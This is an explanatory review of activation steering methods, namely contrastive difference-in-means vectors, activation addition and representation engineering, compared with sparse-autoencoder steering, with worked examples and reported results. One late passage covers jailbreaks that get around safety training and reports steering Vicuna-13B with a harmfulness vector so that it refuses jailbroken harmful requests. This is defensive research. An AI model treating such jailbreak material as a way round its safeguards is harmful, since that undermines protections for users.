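# Contrastive Steering Vectors and Representation Engineering, Compared with Sparse-Autoencoder Steering

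## How steering vectors and sparse dictionaries work

Activation steering controls a language model by changing the numbers it computes while it writes, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. Usually, this means adding a fixed vector at one layer. Choosing the vector is harder, and researchers mostly do it in one of two ways. They can run the model on texts that show a property and on texts that do not, then subtract one average internal state from the other. Or they can train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to break the model's internal states into a large dictionary of directions, and pick one of those directions. Training an SAE takes far more compute than the subtraction method, but the subtraction method steered better on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark.

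### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and starts again. Almost all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same basic design. As *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it, each token starts as a vector, and every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. From here on, "activation" means the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token.

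Each layer only adds to the stream, so a vector added halfway up reaches every layer above unless a layer in between cancels it. The individual numbers in the stream have no fixed meaning, because rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights to match would produce a model that behaves identically. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions rather than interpreting individual numbers.

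Information flows only forwards through the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model has the same activation at the word "bar" in both sentences, since the words that settle its meaning come later. The last token of a text is therefore a common place to collect activations, because it can draw on everything before it.

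### Concepts as directions

Steering rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that many concepts correspond to directions in activation space. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that older language systems assigned to single words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the general claim as a weighted sum:

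h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here h is the activation, each w is the direction of one concept, and each f is a number for how strongly that concept is present. The concept may be a very complicated function of the text, and only the last step, from the strengths to the activation, is linear. A decent argument for expecting this format is that most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, and a neuron in the next layer can detect a concept in a single step if the concept lies along a direction.

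Versions of the linear representation hypothesis differ in how much they claim. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a minimal version, in which a hidden state is just the sum of its concepts' vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the name covers a family of hypotheses that differ on which representations count as the same. Steering needs only the fairly modest claim that moving an activation along a concept's direction should make the concept show up more in the output.

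### The difference in means

Suppose the concept has a name and there are examples of it. Run the model on the positive examples and on the negative ones, record the activations at one layer, and average each group. The difference in means, often shortened to DiffMean, is

v = (mean of positive activations) − (mean of negative activations)

and the steering step, with h as the old activation and h′ as the new one, is

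h′ = h + c·v

where c is the steering coefficient. A negative c pushes away from the concept.

Suppose each activation has three numbers. The positive activations are (3,1,2) and (5,1,0), and the negative ones are (1,1,2) and (1,1,0). The means are (4,1,1) and (1,1,1), and their difference is v = (3,0,0). The second number cancels because it was 1 in every activation, and the third because it varied from text to text in the same way in both groups. Adding half of v to a new activation, (1,2,0), gives (2.5,2,0), which strengthens the concept and leaves the other two numbers unchanged.

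The subtraction cancels unrelated properties only if their averages are the same in the positive and negative examples. If both negative texts had given (1,1,0), the vector would be (3,0,1). It would then include whatever the third number tracks, such as text length, and steering would affect that too. Researchers therefore prefer contrast pairs, which are two inputs that ideally differ only in the property of interest.

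The negative examples used to build a steering vector can express the opposite concept or merely lack the concept. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) calls the first setting contrastive and the second random. For example, a politeness vector can be built by contrasting polite replies with either rude or ordinary ones, and the two resulting vectors may point in different directions.

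The effect of steering depends on the length of v as well as its direction. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) rescales v to length 1. This turns (3,0,0) into (1,0,0), so a coefficient of 1.5 now has the same effect as 0.5 did before. Coefficients from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers scale v the same way.

The same vector v can also detect a concept. A high dot product between v and an activation (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) suggests that the concept is present. A linear probe detects concepts in the same way but finds its direction by training a classifier on the labelled examples, while the difference in means requires only averaging.

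### More concepts than dimensions

A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but a language model presumably has to represent many more concepts than that. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents concepts as directions that are only nearly at right angles. The number of such directions that fit grows exponentially with n.

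Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained toy networks to pass five concepts through two dimensions. When all five concepts were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

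This arrangement causes interference between concepts. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a concept present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. A threshold can filter that out, but if both neighbours of an absent concept are present at that strength, the absent concept registers at about 0.62 and may pass the threshold. Storing concepts this way works well when they are sparse, meaning rarely present, because two neighbours are then rarely present together.

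Superposition also means that recovering the concepts takes more than a weighted sum. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss the smallest case, two concepts in one dimension, in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. As the concepts get rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each concept's variance unexplained.

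### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition without knowing the concepts in advance. It takes an activation x, turns it into a very long list of numbers that are mostly zero, and rebuilds x from that list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who trained SAEs on the AI company Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, used an encoder of the form

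fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

and a decoder of the form

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each SAE feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ, which detects it, and a decoder vector dᵢ, which is what the feature contributes to the rebuilt activation x̂. The numbers bᵢ and the vector b are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activations:

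‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + f₂(x)‖d₂‖ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every active feature, and λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction loss. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower it without making the features any sparser, by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to compensate.

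SAE designs differ. Jørgensen and Hansen use Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. In these SAEs, a feature stays at zero until its input passes a learned threshold, and the penalty counts active features instead of summing their strengths.

The largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features. An average of fewer than 300 were active on each token, and together they explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Any steering method that uses the SAE must also handle the unexplained variance, which could be up to 35 percent of the total.

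### Adding a feature or clamping it

The direct way to steer with SAE feature i is to treat its decoder vector as an ordinary steering vector:

h′ = h + c·dᵢ

The decoder vector is the right one to use for steering because the encoder vector is for detecting the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen explain that a good detector may also contain weights that compensate for other signals, so it may not represent the concept alone.

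Templeton and colleagues clamped features instead. They split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, set feature i to a chosen value a, rebuilt the activation from the edited list, and added the error back unchanged. Most of the terms cancel, and what remains is

h′ = h + (a − fᵢ(h))·dᵢ

So clamping is also addition along dᵢ, but the step size depends on the input. If the target a is 3, clamping adds 2dᵢ at a token where the feature's activation is 1, adds nothing where it is already 3, and subtracts 2dᵢ where it is 5. Addition with a fixed c = 2 adds 2dᵢ in all three cases. Clamping to zero turns a feature off wherever it occurs, which no fixed coefficient can do.

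Wu and colleagues found that clamping did worse on average than adding the decoder vector, despite this apparent advantage. On their overall steering score, which runs from 0 to 2 and combines presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency, adding the vector scored 0.165 and clamping scored 0.088. The gap was much narrower at the later of the two layers they tested in the larger model, where the scores were 0.140 and 0.120. A version of clamping that only raises a feature's activation scored 0.090, so clamping's lower score is probably not due to reducing the activation on tokens where it was already above the target.

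### What each method has to be given

To compute a difference in means, someone must first name the concept and supply examples of it. Both steps are now inexpensive. Wu and colleagues had a language model write their training texts, and the 144 examples they used for each concept cost less than a cent. Researchers can also add a new concept later without any retraining.

The SAE needs no labels or list of concepts, only a large supply of activations and the computing power to train on them. Templeton and colleagues stress that it needs to be trained only once to yield millions of features, and that these can include abstractions nobody thought to look for. Their example is a model trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for directions meaning "black has a piece here", but the model tracked which pieces belonged to the current player and which to the opponent. A steering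 vector built by contrasting black with white would have targeted the wrong distinction. I would not rely too heavily on this example, though, because they also cite a report that SAEs found only 9 of 180 board-state features in such a model.

A trained SAE's features are numbered but not labelled, so someone must work out what each one represents. Usually a language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a short description. A user then searches the descriptions or checks which features respond to a few well-chosen prompts. Wu and colleagues, who took their labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, warn that automatic labels tend to describe single words and miss higher abstractions. The SAE may also have no feature for the wanted concept. Templeton and colleagues thought their dictionaries probably had orders of magnitude too few features to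 cover everything in the model.

### Why strong steering damages the text

With either kind of vector, a coefficient that is too small has no visible effect, and one that is too large makes the model produce nonsense. Templeton and colleagues typically clamped features to between −10 and 10 times their highest observed activation. When they used 100 times that activation, the model typically did something like repeat one token forever.

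Part of the reason is how the model turns scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each token's score and divides each result by their sum, so adding a fixed amount to a token's score multiplies its odds by a fixed factor. For example, three candidate tokens might have scores of 0, 0 and 3, where the first two belong to the concept and the third fits the context. Each unit of steering adds 2 to the first score, 1 to the second and nothing to the third.

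| Coefficient | First concept token | Second concept token | Token that fits the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 90.9% |
| 1 | 24.5% | 9.0% | 66.5% |
| 2 | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

At a coefficient of 5, the context has almost no effect, and even the second concept token has vanished. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then declines as the coefficient grows, and that tokens outside the concept peak earlier than those inside it. There is a usable range of intermediate coefficients where the concept is favoured and the choice of words is still varied. This range shifts with the context, which is a reason not to use one fixed coefficient for every prompt. The proof assumes that each context contains a single concept, which is not true of real text, but they also checked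 their predictions on eleven language models.

Steering can also cause problems in later layers, which learned to work with ordinary activations. For example, adding 100 times (3,0,0) to the earlier activation (1,2,0) gives (301,2,0). Transformer layers rescale their input before using it, which leaves the 2 that carried the rest of the content as less than one percent of the vector's length. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes this kind of drift in length or direction and links it to repetition and less fluent text. Its remedies include shrinking the steered activation back to its original length. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a generative model of natural activations, which can help keep steered activations realistic.

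The trade-off appears regardless of where the vector comes from. Wu and colleagues found that instruction following fell as the coefficient rose in every steering method they tested. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), which steers a model towards particular types of question, reports lower fluency at large coefficients. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tried coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that the target trait peaked at low to moderate values and then weakened, while coherence dropped throughout. Formatting and style traits were the main exception, and some of them improved with larger coefficients.

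## From optimised vectors to a single pair of prompts, 2022 and 2023

Researchers were adding and subtracting vectors inside neural networks well before anyone steered a language model this way. The "king" minus "man" plus "woman" arithmetic dates from 2013. By 2016, a difference in means between smiling and unsmiling faces could make another face smile in an image generator. Tom White, who named this the smile vector, found that it also made faces less masculine, because women smiled more often than men in the photo collection. Giving both sexes equal weight in the averages prevented this.

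### One search per sentence

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, asked whether adding a fixed vector could make a language model write a particular sentence. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters and 12 layers, and left its weights unchanged. For each target sentence they started from a random vector z, added it to the activations, and adjusted it by gradient descent (many small steps, each in the direction that helps most) to maximise

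log p(x₁ | z) + log p(x₂ | x₁, z) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, z) + …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the target. In the middle layers the search almost always succeeded. The model's output scored above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the target text, even when they added z only at the first token. The same search scored 34 at the input embeddings and 7 just before the output.

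A vector that reproduces one known sentence isn't much use for control, but their sentiment experiment was closer to later steering. They found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative review sentences, averaged each group, and subtracted the negative average from the positive one. Adding 1.5 times this difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" changed "bland" to "tasty", while adding it once changed nothing. Subtracting 1.5 times the difference turned praise for a dish into repetitive text about bitter taste. As few as ten examples per group gave competitive results. This was already a difference in means, but it averaged separately optimised vectors, and every new sentence needed its own search.

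### Shifting selected attention heads

Searching for a steering vector by optimisation turned out to be unnecessary, because one can be built from the activations a model computes whenever it reads text. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used such activations to steer models towards true answers. Their data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They paired each question with its listed true and false answers, which produced 5,918 labelled pairs.

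They worked on attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, and each layer has several. For every head, Li and colleagues recorded the output at the last token of each pair and trained a linear probe to separate true answers from false ones. The best probe was right 83.3 percent of the time, while many were no better than chance. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and, as the model wrote, changed each one's output x to

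x′ = x + α·σ·θ

Here θ is the direction from the mean activation for false answers to the mean for true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, and α sets the strength of the shift. The shift is the same at every token, so it can be stored in the model's weights as a constant and adds almost no computation.

Li and colleagues also tried steering along each probe's own direction, but this worked less well than using the difference in means, which only requires averaging over the same data. They scored answers by multiplying the share that were truthful by the share that were informative, because a model could otherwise get a perfect truthfulness score by always declining to comment. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5 percent unsteered, 31.2 with a random direction, 34.8 with the probe direction and 42.3 with the difference in means. The researchers tuned the strength separately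 for each direction, so step size alone does not explain the gap. Using the probes to choose heads did help, since the score was only 35.4 when they shifted all the heads.

The gains were larger on models trained to follow instructions. Alpaca's score doubled, from 32.5 to 65.1, and Vicuna's rose from 51.5 to 74.0. Judging by its scores, though, the share of Vicuna's answers that were informative fell from about 93 to 84 percent. Prompting worked better than the intervention on LLaMA-7B. When each method could use 5 percent of the questions, the model scored 49.5 with worked examples in the prompt, 43.5 with the intervention, and 51.4 with both.

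### Activation addition, step by step

A group led by Alexander Turner reduced the data to two short prompts. They had already steered a small maze-solving network by subtracting activations. *Activation Engineering*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong, dates their first post about a language model to 13 May 2023, a month before Li and colleagues' work appeared there. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) calls the method activation addition, or ActAdd. That first post was mostly about GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. Later versions of the paper added newer models, including LLaMA-3.

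The method has five steps:

1. Choose a contrast pair, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens. GPT-2 splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so "Love" needs one space.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations at one layer, at every token position.
3. Subtract the second set from the first, position by position.
4. Multiply the result by the steering coefficient.
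5. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as the chosen layer, add the result at the first few token positions, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

The result is a short sequence of vectors, one per position, rather than a single vector for every token. The first vector is always zero because both prompts open with the same start-of-text marker, and no later word can affect its activation. ActAdd affects the new tokens only indirectly, through attention heads that read from the altered positions. Turner and colleagues found that adding the vectors later in the prompt steered more strongly, but that altering the last position broke the syntax.

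In their best-known example, GPT-2-XL continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever", which the group had picked as the best of 30 attempts. With another vector, made from "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly", a story that began "I went up to my friend and said" turned to an episode of a show called *Wedding Season*.

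These changes to the activations are large. Turner and colleagues used an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to, and estimated that it made up about 90 percent of the residual stream at those positions. The model still produced coherent text, and a likely reason is that ActAdd changes only the first few positions and leaves the rest of the prompt intact.

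### How well it worked

Turner and colleagues made a steering vector by subtracting GPT-2-XL's activations for a space from its activations for "weddings". They added the vector at one layer at a time, generated 200 completions of 40 tokens for each layer, and searched them for nine words such as "bride" and "married". Steering worked best at the sixth layer, where over 90 percent of completions contained at least one of the words, compared with about 2 percent without steering.

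All of those completions continued one prompt, the line about going up to a friend, which the group chose because it gave the model an opening to mention weddings. The figure may also be sensitive to small changes in the steering vector. In an earlier run with the singular "wedding", using the same prompt, layer and coefficient, completions averaged 0.70 wedding words each, so at most 70 percent of them contained one. On other topics, with a more neutral prompt and GPT-3.5 as the judge, steering raised the share of on-topic completions by only 5 to 20 percent, and by less for "art".

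Side effects were small in the reported tests. The wedding vector lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, by 12.5 percent on sentences from wedding-related documents and left it almost unchanged on other sentences. The vector also had a negligible effect on a test of general knowledge.

To test toxicity, they steered with "Love" minus "Hate" on 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead to offensive text. Automatic tools scored each continuation for toxicity and for disfluency, measured as perplexity under another model. They took the results for rival methods from *PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023), which also used OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta. The PREADD method contrasts output scores instead of activations. It runs the model with and without a prefix that encourages toxicity, then pushes each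 token's score away from its score with the prefix.

| Experiment | Model and method | Toxicity | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | OPT, unsteered | .134 | 8.9 |
| Turner and colleagues | OPT, ActAdd | .112 | 13.8 |
| Turner and colleagues | LLaMA-3, unsteered | .114 | 6.3 |
| Turner and colleagues | LLaMA-3, ActAdd | .108 | 6.7 |
| Pei and colleagues | OPT, unsteered | .152 | 49.9 |
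| Pei and colleagues | OPT, told not to be toxic | .200 | 54.3 |
| Pei and colleagues | OPT, best PREADD version | .122 | 56.6 |

ActAdd reduced OPT's toxicity by about 16 percent and made its text noticeably less fluent. On LLaMA-3, which was less toxic before steering, the reduction was about 5 percent. Turner and colleagues report that ActAdd beat PREADD by 8 percent, with a toxicity score of .112 against .122, but the two scores come from experiments that generated text differently. Pei and colleagues, who tested PREADD, sampled from all possible tokens, while Turner and colleagues sampled only from the most probable ones and penalised repetition. The same unsteered model therefore scored .152 in Pei's experiment and .134 in Turner's, and its disfluency differed more than fivefold. Relative to its own baseline, PREADD cut toxicity by about 20 percent, slightly more than ActAdd did.

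Their claim to the best result on sentiment has a similar weakness, because it compares methods run on different models. The task was to continue a negative film review positively. ActAdd succeeded 66.9 percent of the time on LLaMA-3, while PREADD succeeded 62.4 percent of the time on OPT. On OPT, ActAdd succeeded 56.4 percent of the time.

### Could steering do what no prompt can?

Turner and colleagues wanted steering to do more than control models with little compute. They suspected that models have abilities that prompting fails to bring out, and that steering might reach some of them. They imagined a model trained to imitate eloquent poets and mathematicians who write awkwardly. The model may contain mechanisms for both eloquence and mathematics. But none of its training text was both eloquent and mathematical, so an accurate imitator should give such text a low probability, and perhaps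 no prompt would produce it. Adding vectors could activate both mechanisms at once.

This hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiments support a much weaker one, that ActAdd does more than indirectly insert a word into the prompt. In one test, the vectors for "Anger" and "Calm" were taken from before the first layer, and adding their difference at layer 20 had little or no effect. Activations recorded just before layer 2 sometimes made the text angrier, and those from layer 20 worked best, so the layers in between must contribute something that the bare word lacks. In another test, putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence helped the model predict wedding text about as much as the wedding vector did, but the extra word raised perplexity on unrelated text by 13 percent and the vector did not.

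Nobody would seriously prompt a model by prepending a single noun, though. To support the stronger claim, they would need to find a behaviour that a vector produces but that no prompt found in a thorough search does, and they ran no experiments to look for one.

They also cite their better results over prompting as evidence. The prompt was a single instruction that Pei and colleagues gave to OPT, which was not trained to follow instructions, and it increased toxicity. The instruction did help on film reviews, and the results there are closer when each is measured against its own group's baseline. ActAdd gained more when turning positive reviews negative (26 percentage points against 14), but the instruction gained more when turning negative reviews positive (22 against 12). Li and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt beat the intervention, which is further evidence that prompting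 was not the weaker tool in 2023.

### The trouble with a single pair

ActAdd uses only one pair of prompts, so nothing averages out the unintended differences between them, and small changes in wording could matter a lot. The group found that "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but a lower-case version did almost nothing at the same coefficient, even though its vector was not unusually short. Several slight variations on a pair about the Eiffel Tower being in Rome also worked much less well, and the group could not identify why.

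Turner and colleagues also reported other failures. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" left the model as hostile as before. A vector meant to make the model follow the word "goose" with a scream produced gibberish, so the method could push a topic or a mood but had not made the model follow a conditional rule. When they tried five of their showcase vectors on Llama-13B, three failed, including the one for anger. They mostly reused the layers and coefficients that had worked on GPT-2-XL, so some might have worked with retuning. Having to find a working layer and coefficient by trial and error is still a practical drawback.

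A reader of the original post suggested taking many pairs, averaging their differences, and adding the result at every position. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues later built a method much like this in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Averaging removes differences that vary at random from pair to pair, but not consistent ones like the imbalance that skewed the smile vector.

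## Representation engineering: reading and controlling concepts, October 2023

By the autumn of 2023, several groups were steering models with differences between activations, using different methods and tests. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) tried to turn this work into a research programme, with a general argument for it, a standard way to find directions, and rules about what counts as evidence. Representation reading means finding a direction in activation space that tracks a concept and using it to detect the concept. Representation control means changing activations along such a direction to change the model's behaviour. The two are supposed to check each other, since a direction that can be used both to detect dishonesty and to produce it is more believable than one that only detects it. They tested this on honesty, power-seeking, emotion, bias, memorised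 text and other subjects, mostly with LLaMA-2-Chat, Meta's chat models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

### Top-down or bottom-up

The programme also challenged mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks into circuits. A circuit is a set of neurons or features, with the connections between them, that carries out one step of a computation. Zou and colleagues call this approach bottom-up. Their top-down alternative takes the representation, a pattern of activity across many neurons, as the unit of analysis and does not try to explain how the network computes it. They compare the two approaches to two schools in neuroscience, one that explains thought by the connections between individual neurons and one that explains it by the activity of whole populations.

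Zou and colleagues' best argument for studying representations rather than circuits is that representations are a more useful level of description. Someone could in principle derive human psychology from neurotransmitters, or a program's behavior from its assembly code, but this is rarely a good way to learn about either. Finding circuits also takes a lot of manual work. A weaker argument is that some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers, which Zou and colleagues consider incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. This is evidence against circuits that have no backup components, but a circuit could include them.

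Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that because a large model's weights fill terabytes, any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out the unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. (Dan Hendrycks was also the last-named author of the 2023 paper.) This is a fair worry, but it also applies to a single direction for honesty, which is an even shorter description than a circuit.

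Circuit researchers answer the criticism first by explaining their goal for interpretability. In *Interpretability*, Olah (2021), a founder of the field, explains that he wanted auditors to be able to catch safety problems that nobody had anticipated. A top-down search cannot do this because it starts from a concept that someone has already named. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the same objection to probes and add that models may use concepts humans lack. They also point out that a probe shows a correlation, and the model may not use the information the probe finds. They agree that neurons are the wrong unit, so that part of the criticism does not apply to them. An earlier essay, *Interpretability Dreams*, describes low-level work as a foundation for studying larger structures, in a field where researchers easily misread what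 they see.

The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Zou and colleagues recommend pursuing both approaches, and they use control experiments to try to get beyond correlation. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering models by July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him. But the objection about unnamed concepts still stands.

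### Linear artificial tomography

Zou and colleagues' basic reading method is linear artificial tomography (LAT), a name that alludes to brain scanning. Its three steps are to design the inputs, record activations, and fit a direction.

For a concept such as truthfulness, the model receives a text inside a template that asks about the concept. The template for TruthfulQA, the set of misleading questions that Li and colleagues also used, presents a question and an answer and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The template is meant to make the model assess the text. In a test on utility, meaning how pleasant a described situation is, accuracy fell sharply when the researchers gave the model the scenarios without a template.

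By default, LAT records the activation at the last token of the template, just before the model gives its assessment. It can also use the token for the concept itself, such as "truth" in "truthfulness".

Honesty needs a different set-up because it is something the model does, not a property of a text it reads. Zou and colleagues call such behaviours functions. They use pairs of inputs that differ only in the instruction, which tells the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a dishonest one. The same statement follows both instructions, and they record activations at every token of it.

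To fit the direction, LAT subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and rescales the difference to length 1. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. If the differences d₁, d₂ and so on average to zero, the first principal component is the vector v of length 1 that maximises

(v·d₁)² + (v·d₂)² + (v·d₃)² + …

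This v is the reading vector, and its dot product with a new activation gives a score for the concept. Usually 5 to 128 pairs are enough.

PCA normally starts by subtracting the average from its inputs. If every difference were honest minus dishonest, that average would be the difference in means, so PCA would remove the direction it was meant to find. LAT avoids this for functions by flipping the sign of every second difference. For concepts, it can pair texts at random, so the differences already point both ways.

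Matched pairs matter more for PCA than for a difference in means. Suppose the first number in each activation tracks honesty and differs by 4 between the two members of a pair, while the third tracks text length and differs by 1. The first principal component then points along honesty. If the pairs are badly matched and length differs by 6, it points along length instead, even if the honest text is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half. A difference in means would cancel length in that case, but PCA finds the concept only if it is the largest source of variation within pairs.

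Zou and colleagues saw something like this. Random pairs often worked well, but with so few examples, a small fraction of runs had much lower accuracy because the first component captured a superficial feature.

PCA also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", since v and −v fit the differences equally well, or which layer to use, since it gives a different direction at each one. Zou and colleagues used a few labelled examples to choose the sign and the layer. They still call the method unsupervised because the labels play no part in fitting the direction. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects in *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering* that someone has to build a dataset that varies mainly in the wanted concept, which in practice is much like labelling it.

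### Three controllers and three operations

For control, Zou and colleagues compare three ways to choose how to change the activations. The simplest is to use the reading vector, which takes almost no compute but shifts the activations in the same direction for every input.

A contrast vector depends on the input. The model processes the user's text x once with a positive prompt, such as "Give a truthful answer", and once with a negative one, and the contrast vector at a given layer is

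c(x) = h(x with positive prompt) − h(x with negative prompt)

The method changes the earliest chosen layer first, then recomputes the contrast vector for the next chosen layer before changing it, and so on, because each change makes any vectors computed in advance for later layers out of date. This must be done while the model is answering and takes more than three times the usual computation.

Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) moves that cost into training. It adds small trainable matrices, called adapters, to the model's attention weights and trains them so that the adapted model's activations come close to a shifted target:

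target = h(x) + α·c(x) + β·v

Here h(x) and c(x) come from the original model, v is an optional reading vector, and α and β set the strengths. The loss is the distance between the adapted activation and the target, summed over the chosen layers and counting only response tokens. For honesty, the researchers set α to 5 and β to 0, so they used no reading vector. Training took only 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each. The adapters can then be merged into the weights, which lets the model run at its normal speed. The method is a form of fine-tuning with an unusual target, so Greenblatt argues that the natural comparison is with ordinary fine-tuning, which he does not think the researchers tested.

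Once there is a vector, three operations can apply it. The table uses v = (1,0,0) and a coefficient of 1.

| Operation | Formula | Effect on (2,1,0) | Effect on (−2,1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | h′ = h + c·v | (3,1,0) | (−1,1,0) |
| Piecewise addition | h′ = h + c·sign(h·v)·v | (3,1,0) | (−3,1,0) |
| Projection | h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²)·v | (0,1,0) | (0,1,0) |

Piecewise addition strengthens whichever side the activation is already on, and projection removes the direction altogether.

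Piecewise addition is useful when the right behaviour depends on the input. Zou and colleagues wanted Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests even when they came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safety training. Adding a harmfulness vector could make harmless requests look harmful too, so they also tested piecewise addition. Most of the benefit came from the vector, and the conditional step added a little. With an automatically generated jailbreak, the unsteered model refused 16 percent of harmful requests and followed 98 percent of harmless ones. Addition changed these figures to 81 and 92 percent, and piecewise addition to 83 and 92. The difference between the two methods was larger with a hand-written jailbreak, where refusals of harmful requests rose from 65 percent to 78 with addition and 84 with piecewise addition.

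In the same experiment, reading with the harmfulness vector still separated harmful from harmless requests more than 90 percent of the time when the jailbreaks were present. The activations still contained information about harm, so the jailbreaks probably did not work by making the model represent the requests as harmless.

### Four kinds of evidence

A direction can predict a concept without having any effect on the model's behaviour. Zou and colleagues therefore ask for four kinds of evidence:

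- **Correlation:** the direction predicts the concept in new examples, including ones unlike those used to find it.
- **Manipulation:** strengthening or weakening activity along the direction changes behaviour, which shows that it has a causal effect.
- **Termination:** removing the direction makes the model worse at the task, which suggests that the model needs it.
- **Recovery:** after a complete removal of the concept, putting back only this direction restores performance, which suggests that it is sufficient.

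They used the first three to compare five ways of finding a utility direction in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. For manipulation, they had the model finish 250 half-written scenarios, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted, and checked whether a sentiment classifier rated the first completion as more positive. For termination, they projected the direction out and measured how much accuracy fell.

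Logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, had the best accuracy at detection, but adding or subtracting its direction hardly changed what the model wrote. Subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", much as in ActAdd, gave a direction that did well at both detection and manipulation, but removing it caused no noticeable loss. PCA and clustering both had a clear effect in all three tests. Clustering sorts the activations into two groups without labels and subtracts one group's average from the other's. The difference in means did best overall.

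In this experiment, from the paper that introduced LAT, averaging with labels worked better than the PCA step. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that probe directions steer worse than differences in means. One concept in one model is weak evidence for a general ranking, and Wu and colleagues later compared LAT with the difference in means on many more concepts. Greenblatt argues from the same results that an ordinary probe seems to work just as well for someone who only wants to detect a concept, and that it is unclear how much it matters that the probe's direction cannot steer.

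Elsewhere the paper relies mainly on correlation and manipulation. One of the better manipulation experiments tested recall of memorised text. LLaMA-2-13B completed 89.3 percent of a set of famous quotations word for word. Subtracting a vector that separated famous literary openings from invented ones cut this to 37.9 percent, while a version of the vector with its entries shuffled left it at 87.4 percent. The model's accuracy on the dates of historical events fell only from 97.2 to 96.2 percent, so the vector had not simply damaged its memory for facts.

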